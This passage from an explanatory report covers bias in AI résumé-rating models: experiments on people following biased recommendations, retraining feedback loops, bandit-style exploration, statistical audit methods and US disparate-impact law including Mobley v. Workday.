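The ratio compares all women with all men who had a CV available, not only those qualified for a particular job. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, the lists would include more men even without prejudice. Comparing people within each of 87 job categories reduces this problem, but recruiters still contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85% of them. However, the categories are broad, and the data don't show whom the employers hired.

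### When people follow a biased recommendation

An experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had a much less encouraging result. They recruited participants online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and had them choose three of five applicants to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four had work histories of about equal quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified. All the applicants had male names, and the résumés also signaled race through membership in student and cultural organizations. Participants had four minutes for each set of applicants, and the analysis covers 1,526 sets.

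The researchers simulated the recommendations, so they could control which race was favored and how strongly. They based the moderate level of bias on the behavior of three real embedding models. The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as construction manager.

| Simulated recommendations | Recommendations favoring white applicants | Participants favoring white applicants |
|---|---|---|
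| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias toward white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Without recommendations, participants showed no clear racial preference. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. They resisted a little only when the bias was extreme. Doubts about the software gave limited protection. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favor white applicants for high-status jobs when the recommendations always favored the other group.

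Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take a test of their unconscious associations between race and social status. Those participants chose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment made the recommendations easy to follow because the four qualified applicants were about equally good. Participants lost nothing by choosing the recommended ones, and someone with four minutes might reasonably use the software to break a tie. The results therefore don't show that people would follow a biased model if it recommended a clearly weaker applicant. But employers often choose between similar applicants, and a small bias matters most in those cases.

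### Why the two studies differ

Recruiters at Jobindex could also search a large database beyond the model's list, and the candidates they found there after checking the list were the most balanced set in the study. Participants in the experiment had only five applicants, one of them unqualified, so they could not search for someone the software had missed.

The recruiters also saw less about each person's identity, because Jobindex hides names, photographs, dates of birth and sex, while the experiment deliberately made race obvious. Hiding this information can't explain why recruiters chose a more balanced set than the model did, since some CVs still reveal a person's sex. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been trying for a more diverse list, perhaps without realizing it. The recruiters may also have given weight to different qualifications than the model did.

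Experience and time may also have mattered. The recruiters were professionals who could skip the list whenever they thought it wouldn't help, whereas the participants were members of the public with a time limit. But Kaya and Bogers cite earlier research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given a high-quality AI tool, apparently because they paid less attention.

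The two studies' results are more similar than they first appear. At Jobindex, the candidates recruiters chose from the model's list were less balanced (0.791) than those other recruiters found without it (0.813). This is consistent with the list influencing recruiters, although the difference is small and the jobs were not the same. In both studies, people also reduced the strongest imbalances but did not remove them.

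The experiment is better evidence than the Jobindex data that recommendations change people's decisions, because the researchers controlled what each participant saw. The Jobindex data better reflect how professionals work, but they can't show what the same recruiters would have done for the same jobs without the list. An employer could find out by showing the list for a random half of its vacancies and comparing whom its recruiters contact with and without it.

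## Retraining on the model's own selections

A company that keeps using a résumé-rating model will eventually have hiring records that the model helped to create. If it retrains on those records, the model's selections become training data for the next model. This is a feedback loop, and it has four steps:

1. The model selects some applicants.
2. Only those applicants get interviews or jobs, so only they produce outcomes.
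3. The company trains the next model on those outcomes.
4. The new data contain little or nothing about the kinds of people the last model passed over, so the next model tends to pass them over again.

In the example with 400 applicants, retraining on the model's own selections raised the penalty for softball from 0.20 to 0.50. This assumes the company discards the recruiters' old decisions and the same mix of people applies every year. The second model then passes the same people as the first, so the third is identical to the second and the penalty stays at 0.50. If the company keeps the old records and adds the new ones, the penalty is 0.35 after one retraining and 0.40 after two, and it continues to rise toward 0.50.

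### Copying a gap and compounding it

Another toy example tracks only the numbers of men and women. Half of the applicants each year are women, and the first model selects women at 0.8 times the rate of men. Women therefore make up 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of the people selected. The table shows their share in later rounds under two assumptions.

| Round | Each model copies the last one | Each model adds the same distortion again |
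|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 44% | 39% |
| 3 | 44% | 34% |
| 4 | 44% | 29% |
| 5 | 44% | 25% |

The gap between men's and women's selection rates persists but doesn't grow if each model only copies the selections it was trained on. If each model instead adds the distortion again, reducing women's selection rate relative to men's by another 20%, that ratio is 0.8ⁿ after n rounds. By the fifth round, a man is about three times as likely as a woman to be selected.

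A company can fairly be described as copying the prejudice in its past decisions if its model reproduces past selection rates and its cutoff is no stricter than before. A company that never retrains its model gets a similar result, and Li and colleagues write that firms commonly train a model once and don't retrain it.

Bias compounds only if each round adds a new distortion, which a prejudiced manager can do. Suppose the first model shortlists women at 0.8 times the rate of men, and the manager choosing from that shortlist again picks women at 0.8 times the rate of men. Women are then selected at 0.64 times the rate of men overall, and the next model learns that ratio. The disparity grows even though the manager's prejudice stays the same, because each model passes on the combined effect of the manager's earlier choices.

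Training can also add a distortion, for example by giving too much weight to weak cues. A strict cutoff can add one too, although the softball example shows that its effect may stop after one round. People can counteract the distortion. Recruiters at Jobindex contacted a more balanced set of candidates than the model ranked highest, so a model trained to copy the recruiters' choices might narrow the gap.

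### How new human decisions limit the growth

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out when this kind of loop stays stable. In their setup, each round adds m examples that people have labeled and k that the latest model has labeled. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

They call a training method faithful if the bias in a model's output is always within a small amount δ (delta) of the bias in its training data. The bias could be, for instance, men's share of the people selected. If a method is faithful and does not get less so as the data grow, the output never drifts further from the original human decisions than

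δ × (m + k)/m,

however many rounds there are.

The limit comes from a shrinking series. Suppose the model labels a share q of the new examples. The first model adds an error of δ. At most a share q of that error carries over into the next model, which adds its own δ, and so on. The total is at most

δ + qδ + q²δ + … = δ/(1 − q),

and 1 − q is m/(m + k). If δ is 2 percentage points, the drift cannot exceed 4 points when people label half of the new examples, or 10 points when they label a fifth of them. If people label none, the formula gives no limit.

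A company could therefore control a feedback loop by having recruiters judge some applicants without seeing the model's scores. But the formula only limits drift from the original human decisions, and any prejudice in those decisions remains.

A model that always gives the likelier answer widens a gap, and retraining it on its own answers adds the wider gap to its training data. Suppose a collection has similar-looking pictures of healthcare workers, two-thirds of them labeled "nurse". If the model labels every new picture "nurse", the share with that label rises to 83% once there are as many new pictures as old ones. If it labels a random two-thirds of the new pictures "nurse", the share stays at 67%.

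Taori and Hashimoto found both stable and unstable loops. In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share that the model labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labeled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half of them.

The other experiment used the photographs of activities in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification. In the activities where women were the majority, they were 70% of the people. They were about 90% in the first model's predictions and 97% or 95% after 16 rounds, depending on how many of the labels came from models. Most of the increase therefore came from the first training run, before there was any feedback, although after that run the share could rise by only about 10 more points. In activities with mostly men, the predictions drifted quickly toward men.

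These results assume that the human decisions and the mix of new examples never change, and that every example gets a label from a person or a model. The second assumption fits a company that trains on whether applicants were selected, but not one that trains on job performance, because the applicants it rejects have no performance label.

### When the people passed over stay unknown

Suppose half of all men and half of all women would do well in a certain job. A company has hired 100 men, of whom 50 did well, and four women, of whom one did well. It estimates that women have a 25% chance of doing well, hires only men from then on, and never finds out that it was wrong.

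If three of the four women had done well, the estimate would have been 75%. The company would have hired more women, seen that about half of them did well, and lowered its estimate. So further hiring tends to correct an estimate that is too high, but one that is too low can last indefinitely. Small groups are most at risk of being underestimated in this way. The chance that no more than one of four women does well is 31%, but a group of 100 men would almost never produce such a misleading result.

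*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that take turns hiring one worker each and share what they learn about the people they hire. No firm is prejudiced and the groups are equally skilled, but firms have to learn separately how to interpret each group's qualifications. When the groups are equally large, serious hiring mistakes become rarer as the data grow. But if one group is larger, firms sometimes never learn the smaller group's true ability, which the paper calls perpetual underestimation. As a result, the expected losses from these mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of hires.

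A résumé rater that uses one formula for everyone doesn't quite fit this theory. But it could underestimate an uncommon feature, such as a degree from a small women's college, in the same way.

The same reasoning suggests that retraining could correct the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described. If a model trained on past hires' performance overrates women, the company will hire more of them, and data on how they perform can correct the model's ratings, provided that managers judge their performance fairly.

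Full automation could make underestimation worse. In Cowgill's account, a model learns about unconventional applicants from the interviews they get by chance, and a model that always applies the same rule doesn't produce those interviews.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that retraining does not create this kind of loop if the data include outcomes for both accepted and rejected applicants. Employers rarely have outcomes for the applicants they reject.

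### The policing example

One of the best-known studies of this problem is about police patrols. Los Angeles and other US cities used a program called PredPol, which predicted crime from past incidents to help police decide where to patrol. Officers then recorded the crimes they found, and those records went back into the program.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the danger with an urn containing red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random, and the only officer goes to the matching neighborhood. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color is added.

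If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each color there were at the start. If there was one of each, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The process never reveals that the crime rates are the same. If A's crime rate is 10% and B's is 11%, B's share of patrols approaches 100%.

Including crimes reported by residents can reduce the distortion, because those reports don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in Oakland to compare two areas, one with 57% of their combined drug crime. If the model learns only from crimes that officers discover, it eventually sends all patrols to that area. If reported crimes count equally with discovered ones, their formula gives the area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to its share of crime but still too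 high.

The proposed remedy discards some of the records. If police go to A 90% of the time, the program drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. This cancels the effect of the extra patrols. When the researchers simulated a year of PredPol 300 times, its predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right level. With the correction, the predictions were still noisy but varied around that level.

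*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 finding by Sankin and colleagues that the predictive policing software PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods. This is evidence of a disparity in real use, but the original crime records can also produce such a disparity without any feedback.

Ensign and colleagues compare policing with hiring, since an employer also sees results only for the people it hires. But their urn model uses a count of crimes, which rises with the number of patrols. A model that predicts how likely a hire is to do well estimates a rate, and hiring twice as many men doesn't by itself raise the share of men who do well. The policing example is closer to a model that rates applicants by their resemblance to the current staff, because each additional man hired makes the staff more male.

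In hiring, a company can apply the remedy by giving extra weight to the few people it hired from a group it usually passes over, but it can't do this if it hired no one from that group.

### Giving credit for uncertainty

A company can avoid permanently underestimating some applicants by interviewing some people partly to learn about them. Computer scientists call this "exploration", and they use "exploitation" for choosing whoever looks best on current evidence. Bandit algorithms balance the two. They are named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler with several machines must decide how long to keep testing each one.

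Li and colleagues tested this idea on the records of the large US company described earlier. They trained a model on interviewed applicants from 2016 and 2017, then had it choose among the 39,947 applications that arrived from January 2018 to April 2019. They retrained it after every 100 applicants, using the outcomes of people it had selected. This is the ordinary model whose results appeared earlier. A second model started from the same predictions but added a bonus for uncertainty:

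score = Ê[Y | X] + αB, where B = √((X − X̄)′ V⁻¹ (X − X̄)).

The first term is the predicted chance that the company would hire the applicant after an interview. X is the applicant's features, X̄ is their average, and V is the variation in the features, summed over all the training examples. B is therefore large for someone with an unusual combination of features. The researchers set α, the weight on the bonus, at 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval.

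Suppose the formula uses a single yes-or-no feature, whether someone studied theater, and 50 of the 1,000 people in the training data did. X̄ is 0.05, and V is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 47.5. A theater graduate gets a bonus of 1.96 × 0.95/√47.5, or 0.27, while everyone else gets 0.01. If the predicted chances are 10% for a theater graduate and 30% for another applicant, their scores are 0.37 and 0.31, and the theater graduate gets the interview. With 20 times as much data in the same proportions, the theater graduate's bonus falls to 0.06, and the other applicant gets the interview.

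| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The uncertainty bonus reversed the ordinary model's effect on racial diversity while keeping most of the improvement in hiring. Both models selected more women than the recruiters did. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13% of the applicant pool but nearly twice that share of the bonus model's selections, although the model was not designed to increase diversity. These applicants' bonuses were only slightly larger on average, but a small advantage can matter a lot when a company interviews only about one applicant in 18, as this one did.

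The gain for Black and Hispanic applicants came mostly from the share of Asian applicants, which fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43%. Asian applicants were common in this pool, so being Asian added little to the bonus for novelty. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the bonus model, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the Asian share rose to 63%. Li and colleagues suggest that Asian applicants' less common work and educational backgrounds then stood out more.

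### How the researchers estimated the missing outcomes

The company had interviewed only some of the people the models chose, so nobody knows how the others would have done. Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates in the table by using interviewed applicants to represent similar ones who were not interviewed. If recruiters had interviewed one in 20 applicants of a certain type, and the model would select every applicant of that type, each interviewed person counted 20 times. This method works only if the recruiters didn't use important information that was missing from the data. The earlier comparison of strict and lenient recruiters supports that assumption.

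The models did better than the recruiters in two other checks. One used only people the company had interviewed. The researchers ranked them by each model's score and by how likely recruiters were to choose them, then compared the top halves of the rankings. The company had hired 16.6% of the people who were only in the bonus model's top half and 6.3% of those who were only in the recruiters' top half. The bonus model also did slightly better than the ordinary one in this test, at 10.7% to 8.2%, so it is unclear which of the two finds better candidates.

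The other check used borderline applicants who got an interview only because they happened to get a lenient recruiter. Those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired. Applicants whom the bonus model scored highly were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those whom the ordinary model scored highly were less likely to be.

The simulation also gave the model less feedback than it would get in actual use. If the model selected 50 theater graduates but the company had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. It would stay uncertain for longer and keep awarding larger bonuses than a model in actual use, so the figure of 24.3% may be somewhat higher than a company would see in practice.

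The study doesn't show the usual feedback loop, in which each round of retraining reduces a group's share of selections. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned much during the 16 months, so the drop from 9.4% to 4.2% probably came mainly from the original training data. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the bonus model's selections showed no downward trend either.

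To see how the models would respond to a larger change, the researchers simulated a steady rise in Black applicants' hiring prospects until the company would hire every one it interviewed. Both models eventually adjusted, but the ordinary model took much longer because it had selected so few Black applicants to learn from. When the researchers instead simulated a decline in minority applicants' prospects, the bonus model selected far fewer of them. Exploration lets a model learn how well a group's applicants do, but doesn't guarantee the group a share of the interviews.

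A quota guarantees Black and Hispanic applicants a share of the selections, but the one in this study did poorly. Li and colleagues made the ordinary model's selections match the racial and ethnic makeup of the applicant pool in every batch of 100, so it selected about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however strong or weak the batch was. Only about 10% of its selections would have been hired, roughly the same as for the recruiters. A quota applied over a longer period might do better.

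### Where exploration falls short

Exploration helps only if the outcomes are reasonably fair. In this study the outcome was a hiring decision, so if interviewers were prejudiced, extra interviews would have taught the model their prejudice more precisely.

In *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025) examined a case in which prejudice grows. People tend to favor others like themselves, and new hires later join the hiring committee. In one version of their model, a group's apparent value is its true value multiplied by its share of past hires. Suppose group A has a true value of 0.4 and 80% of past hires, while group B has a true value of 0.6 and 20%. A's apparent value is then 0.32 and B's is 0.12, so the company hires more people from A, which increases A's share of hires and raises its apparent value further.

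A standard uncertainty bonus can fail here because the extra data are biased too. Correcting the bias would be hard even if the company knew its exact size, because the company would have to divide B's ratings by 0.2, which would make every random error five times larger.

Faw and colleagues prove that a simpler rule works well if it runs long enough. The company hires the same number of people from each group and drops a group only when the evidence against it is clear. Once the two groups have equal shares of past hires, they appear to be worth 0.20 and 0.30, which is the right order. A real employer could not easily hire equal numbers from every group for long, but the result shows why a brief trial may not be enough.

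Komiyama and Noda favor temporary measures. One is a subsidy for hiring people from the underestimated group until firms have enough data to judge that group accurately. Another is the Rooney Rule, which requires an employer to interview at least one minority finalist for each job. The interview gives the candidate a chance to correct a low estimate. But the rule can also take a finalist's place from a stronger majority candidate, so they recommend ending it once the group is no longer underestimated. They list Amazon among the companies that have adopted a version of the rule.

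### Effects on who applies

A model's decisions can also affect later ones by changing who applies, since people who expect rejection may stop applying. Pagan and colleagues illustrate this with a model of college admissions, in which a group with a low admission rate becomes discouraged and shrinks as a share of later applicants. They also mention speech-recognition products, which work less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using a product, its later training data contain even fewer of their voices.

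In hiring, this could turn a stable gap into a growing one. If women's share of applicants each year equals their share of the people selected the year before, the model that always selects women at 0.8 times men's rate will select 44% women in the first year, 39% in the second and 34% in the third, the same decline as with compounding. The impact ratio stays at 0.8, so an employer who checked only that number would see no change. The example exaggerates, since most applicants don't know whom an employer selected last year. Pagan and colleagues' evidence for the effect comes from theoretical models, not from records of who applied for jobs.

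An employer that uses a general language model does not start a retraining loop unless it trains the model on its own decisions. But if the model gives higher ratings to résumés written in its own style, more applicants may use it to write theirs. Xu and colleagues warn that one model's style could become entrenched over repeated hiring cycles. Their simulation did not test this, because it compared people competing for a single set of interview places.

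### How much researchers have seen in real hiring

Most of what researchers know about these loops comes from mathematics and simulation. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and criticized the field's simulations for relying on ad hoc assumptions, which make them hard to compare. They also noted that loops can reduce bias as well as increase it.

Recent work still relies on simulation. A model can become unfair over time even if its first decisions are fair, so *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates many possible futures for a system. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) includes a hiring simulation in which a program learns to build a team. The program receives the correct decision, calculated from a score of each applicant's quality, whereas real employers don't find out whether they were right to reject someone.

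The study by Li and colleagues comes closest to real hiring because it uses a company's actual applicants and outcomes. But the company never used the models to choose whom to interview, and the researchers found no company that used a bandit algorithm for hiring. None of these studies followed an employer's model through several rounds of retraining on its own selections.

No public record shows that Amazon retrained its tool on people the tool had recommended. The bias that Amazon found by 2015 could have come entirely from the original résumés. Some writers nevertheless describe such loops as established fact. For example, *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) says that hiring tools used by Amazon and others create "runaway feedback loops".

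## Testing a résumé rater and meeting the law

An employer can test a résumé rater without reading its weights. In an outcome audit, the tester compares how often the model recommends real applicants from different groups. In a paired-résumé test, the tester gives the model résumés that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the name. A model can pass either test and fail the other.

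### An outcome audit in numbers

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and a model recommends 120 of the men and 56 of the women. The auditor takes three steps.

1. Work out the selection rates. The model recommended 120/600, or 20%, of the men and 56/400, or 14%, of the women.
2. Divide the lower rate by the higher one. The impact ratio is 0.14/0.20, or 0.70.
3. Check how easily chance could produce such a gap.

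For the last step, the auditor finds the overall selection rate, 176/1,000 or 0.176, and then calculates

z = (0.20 − 0.14) / √(0.176 × 0.824 × (1/600 + 1/400)) = 0.06/0.0246 = 2.44.

The denominator is the standard error, roughly the gap to expect from chance if the model treats men and women alike. The actual gap is 2.44 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 1.5% of the time.

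Lawyers call the warning level of 0.8 the four-fifths rule. Following US guidance, Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. A z that large occurs by chance 5% of the time. The model in the example meets both conditions for adverse impact.

An auditor needs both conditions because the number of applicants affects z but not the ratio. If the model had recommended 30 of 150 men and 14 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be only 1.22, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 22% of the time. With 60,000 men and 40,000 women, selection rates of 20% and 19% give a z of 3.9, so chance is a poor explanation. But the ratio is 0.95, and few people would call the gap large.

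A significance test can miss a serious gap when few people apply. Suppose 30 men and 30 women apply and the model recommends 15 of the men. It could recommend as few as eight women, a ratio of 0.53, and z would still be below 1.96. The four-fifths rule is also lenient when the model recommends most applicants. A model that recommends 95% of men and 77% of women passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it turns down women 4.6 times as often as men.

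### Why each job needs its own audit

An employer that adds up the results for several jobs can miss a failure at one of them. In the table, the same 600 men and 400 women apply for two jobs.

| Job | Men recommended | Women recommended | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 of 500 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Customer support | 30 of 100 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 1.00 |
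| Both together | 130 of 600 (21.7%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 1.15 |

For the software job, women pass at half the men's rate (z = 2.36). In the totals, women pass at a slightly higher rate than men because most of the women applied for the job with the higher pass rate.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any of them. Suppose the model recommends 10% of applicants for one job and 40% for another, regardless of sex. If 300 men apply for each job, while 300 women apply for the first and 100 for the second, the model recommends 25% of the men and 17.5% of the women overall. The pooled ratio is 0.70, the same as in the first example.

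In the pymetrics records, the ratios passed when all positions were pooled, but many individual positions failed. Grouping the positions by type of occupation still hid nearly all of these failures. Architecture and engineering was the only type in which any group's ratio fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias, partly by constraining its models during training to avoid adverse impact. Outside researchers found these constraints when they inspected seven of the models in a study that the company funded.

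An employer that tests 100 perfectly fair jobs separately should expect about five false alarms, with z above 1.96 or below −1.96. To limit false alarms, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the results from least to most probable if only chance were at work. It then finds the last result whose probability is no more than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its rank and m is the number of tests, and keeps that result and all those ranked above it. On average, at most about 5% of the results it keeps should be false alarms.

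The correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the original 136 may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer with a bad result.

### The paired-résumé test

The race test that Gao and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, with 24,024 pairs of applicants, shows how the arithmetic works. In 953 pairs, the model accepted only the applicant with the white-sounding name. In 443 pairs, it accepted only the one with the Black-sounding name. In the other 22,628, it gave both applicants the same answer. Those pairs add equally to both groups' acceptance rates, so the gap is

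(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the 1,396 pairs with different answers. If neither kind of name had an advantage, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favor each side. With b pairs favoring one side and c the other, the test calculates

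χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 = 186.

Subtracting 1 makes a small adjustment because counts are whole numbers. Chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance.

An auditor who ignored the pairing and used the formula from the outcome audit would get a z of about 8, compared with nearly 14 (the square root of 186) from McNemar's test. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both applicants in a pair have the same qualifications, so differences between strong and weak résumés can't obscure the effect of the name.

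A small test can still miss an effect. With 224 pairs and the same pattern of answers, the rater would favor the white-sounding name in about nine pairs and the Black-sounding name in about four, and χ² would be only 1.2. An auditor would need around 600 pairs to have a 50% chance of detecting a gap like this one.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job advertisement for four pairs, so an odd advertisement could affect all four. To allow for this, they drew 6,006 advertisements at random from their set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the gaps ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

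The number of pairs with different answers shows how often the name changes the outcome, even if the gap is zero. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its answer with the name in 5.8% of pairs. Had those pairs split evenly, there would have been no gap, but one applicant in each pair would still have lost an interview because of a name. Gemma-4-31B changed its answer in 547 pairs, about 2%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3,643, about 15%. An auditor could also compare pairs of white-sounding names with each other to find out how much of this is related to race.

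### What the tests miss

A paired-résumé test shows only how a rater responds to the details the tester changes. Swapping first names on résumés given to Amazon's tool might have produced no difference in ratings, because the tool's known penalties were for the word "women's" and two colleges. A company could test those terms too, but only if someone thought of them first.

An outcome audit covers every word on the résumé, including proxies nobody has noticed. But the auditor can't tell from the results whether a gap between groups comes from prejudice or from a difference in qualifications. The auditor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many applicants don't say.

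Neither test measures how often the model is wrong about each group. Suppose a model rates 100 men and 100 women as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well in the job | 40 | 40 |
| Recommended | 40 | 40 |
| Recommended and would do well | 32 | 20 |
| Would do well but not recommended | 8 | 20 |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, yet the model turns down half of the capable women and only a fifth of the capable men. This could happen if it had been trained mostly on male employees and had learned which details predict success for men but not which predict it for women. It could also pass the paired test, by giving identical résumés the same score whatever the name. Managers would later see that 80% of the recommended men did well but only 50% of the recommended women did, and might conclude that the model had rated women too highly.

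To find such a difference, the employer has to know how rejected applicants would have done. It could interview a random sample of them and grade the interviews without showing the interviewers the model's scores.

The two tests also don't measure whether the scores predict anything. A program that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 and no systematic preference for any name. Amazon's tool was reportedly little better than random selection at finding good applicants, and it was also less fair.

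An employer can check whether the scores predict performance by comparing hires' scores with how well they later do, but this will usually make the relationship look weaker than it is among all applicants. Suppose scores and performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, both follow bell curves, and the company hires the top 20% by score. Among those hires, the correlation is about 0.26, because everyone with a low score is missing. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how widely the scores varied among all applicants, so the employer should keep the scores of the people it rejects.

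### Evidence of amplification

An audit of a model's recommendations alone cannot show that the model amplified a prejudice. In the first example, the model recommended 20% of men and 14% of women. If recruiters had chosen 20% of the same men and 18% of the same women, the model tripled a gap of 2 points. If they had chosen 20% and 14%, it reproduced their gap, and if they had chosen 20% and 10%, it narrowed it. The model's impact ratio is 0.70 in all three cases.

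The auditor therefore also needs the training labels or a human baseline, such as recruiters' decisions about past applicants who were not in the training data. In a paired-résumé test, recruiters can judge the same pairs as the model without seeing its ratings. A vendor's published audit normally includes neither the training labels nor a human baseline.

### Prejudice that nobody intended

National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes the two main theories of employment discrimination in US law. Disparate treatment requires proof that the employer discriminated on purpose. Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it.

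The second theory matters for résumé raters because there may be no discriminatory intent to prove. In the softball example, a woman who sued for disparate treatment would struggle to name anyone who meant to treat her worse, especially once the recruiters who preferred men had retired.

An applicant claiming disparate impact would have to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Under Title VII, the federal law that covers race and sex, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win if a less discriminatory practice would have served the same need. The law on age discrimination gives an easier defense to employers, who need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

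An impact ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that an employer broke the law. The employer should also know whether its scores predict job performance, because it will have trouble defending them as job-related if they don't.

### The federal government's retreat

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal enforcement agency, helped write. The EEOC and the Justice Department no longer enforce the theory behind it.

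On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the two agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Both then dropped the theory (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). The EEOC also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software.

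On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact under Title VII is unconstitutional. In its announcement, the department argued that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal results whatever its likely intent.

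National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits or state-law claims. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. Lawyers disagree about which agencies must follow the opinion. The August article in the National Law Review says it binds all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC.

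The EEOC also plans to rescind its guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC expects other agencies to remain free to apply the guidelines. Employers will still be able to do the four-fifths calculation just as easily, but they may lose the official explanation of how to show that a test with adverse impact is job-related.

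### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US case is a private lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. No court has found that the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

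The plaintiffs allege that Workday trained its software on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past prejudice, as in the second toy calculation about Amazon. Workday disputes this. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and that the plaintiffs argue the college's name could have revealed his race. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim go ahead.

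Lin also let the plaintiffs sue Workday as an agent of the employers. The ruling covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening by criteria an employer chose, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*.

On May 16, 2025, in *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Lin granted preliminary certification of a nationwide collective of applicants aged 40 and over. A collective includes only people who choose to join, whereas a class normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. The standard at this stage is low, roughly whether the claims are plausible, and certification only lets the court notify other applicants. Workday argued that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could have been denied one. Lin disagreed and gave the example of an applicant whose skills the software rated a "low" match for a job.

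In March 2026, Judge Lin ruled that the federal age law lets job applicants as well as employees sue for disparate impact, according to HR Dive. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

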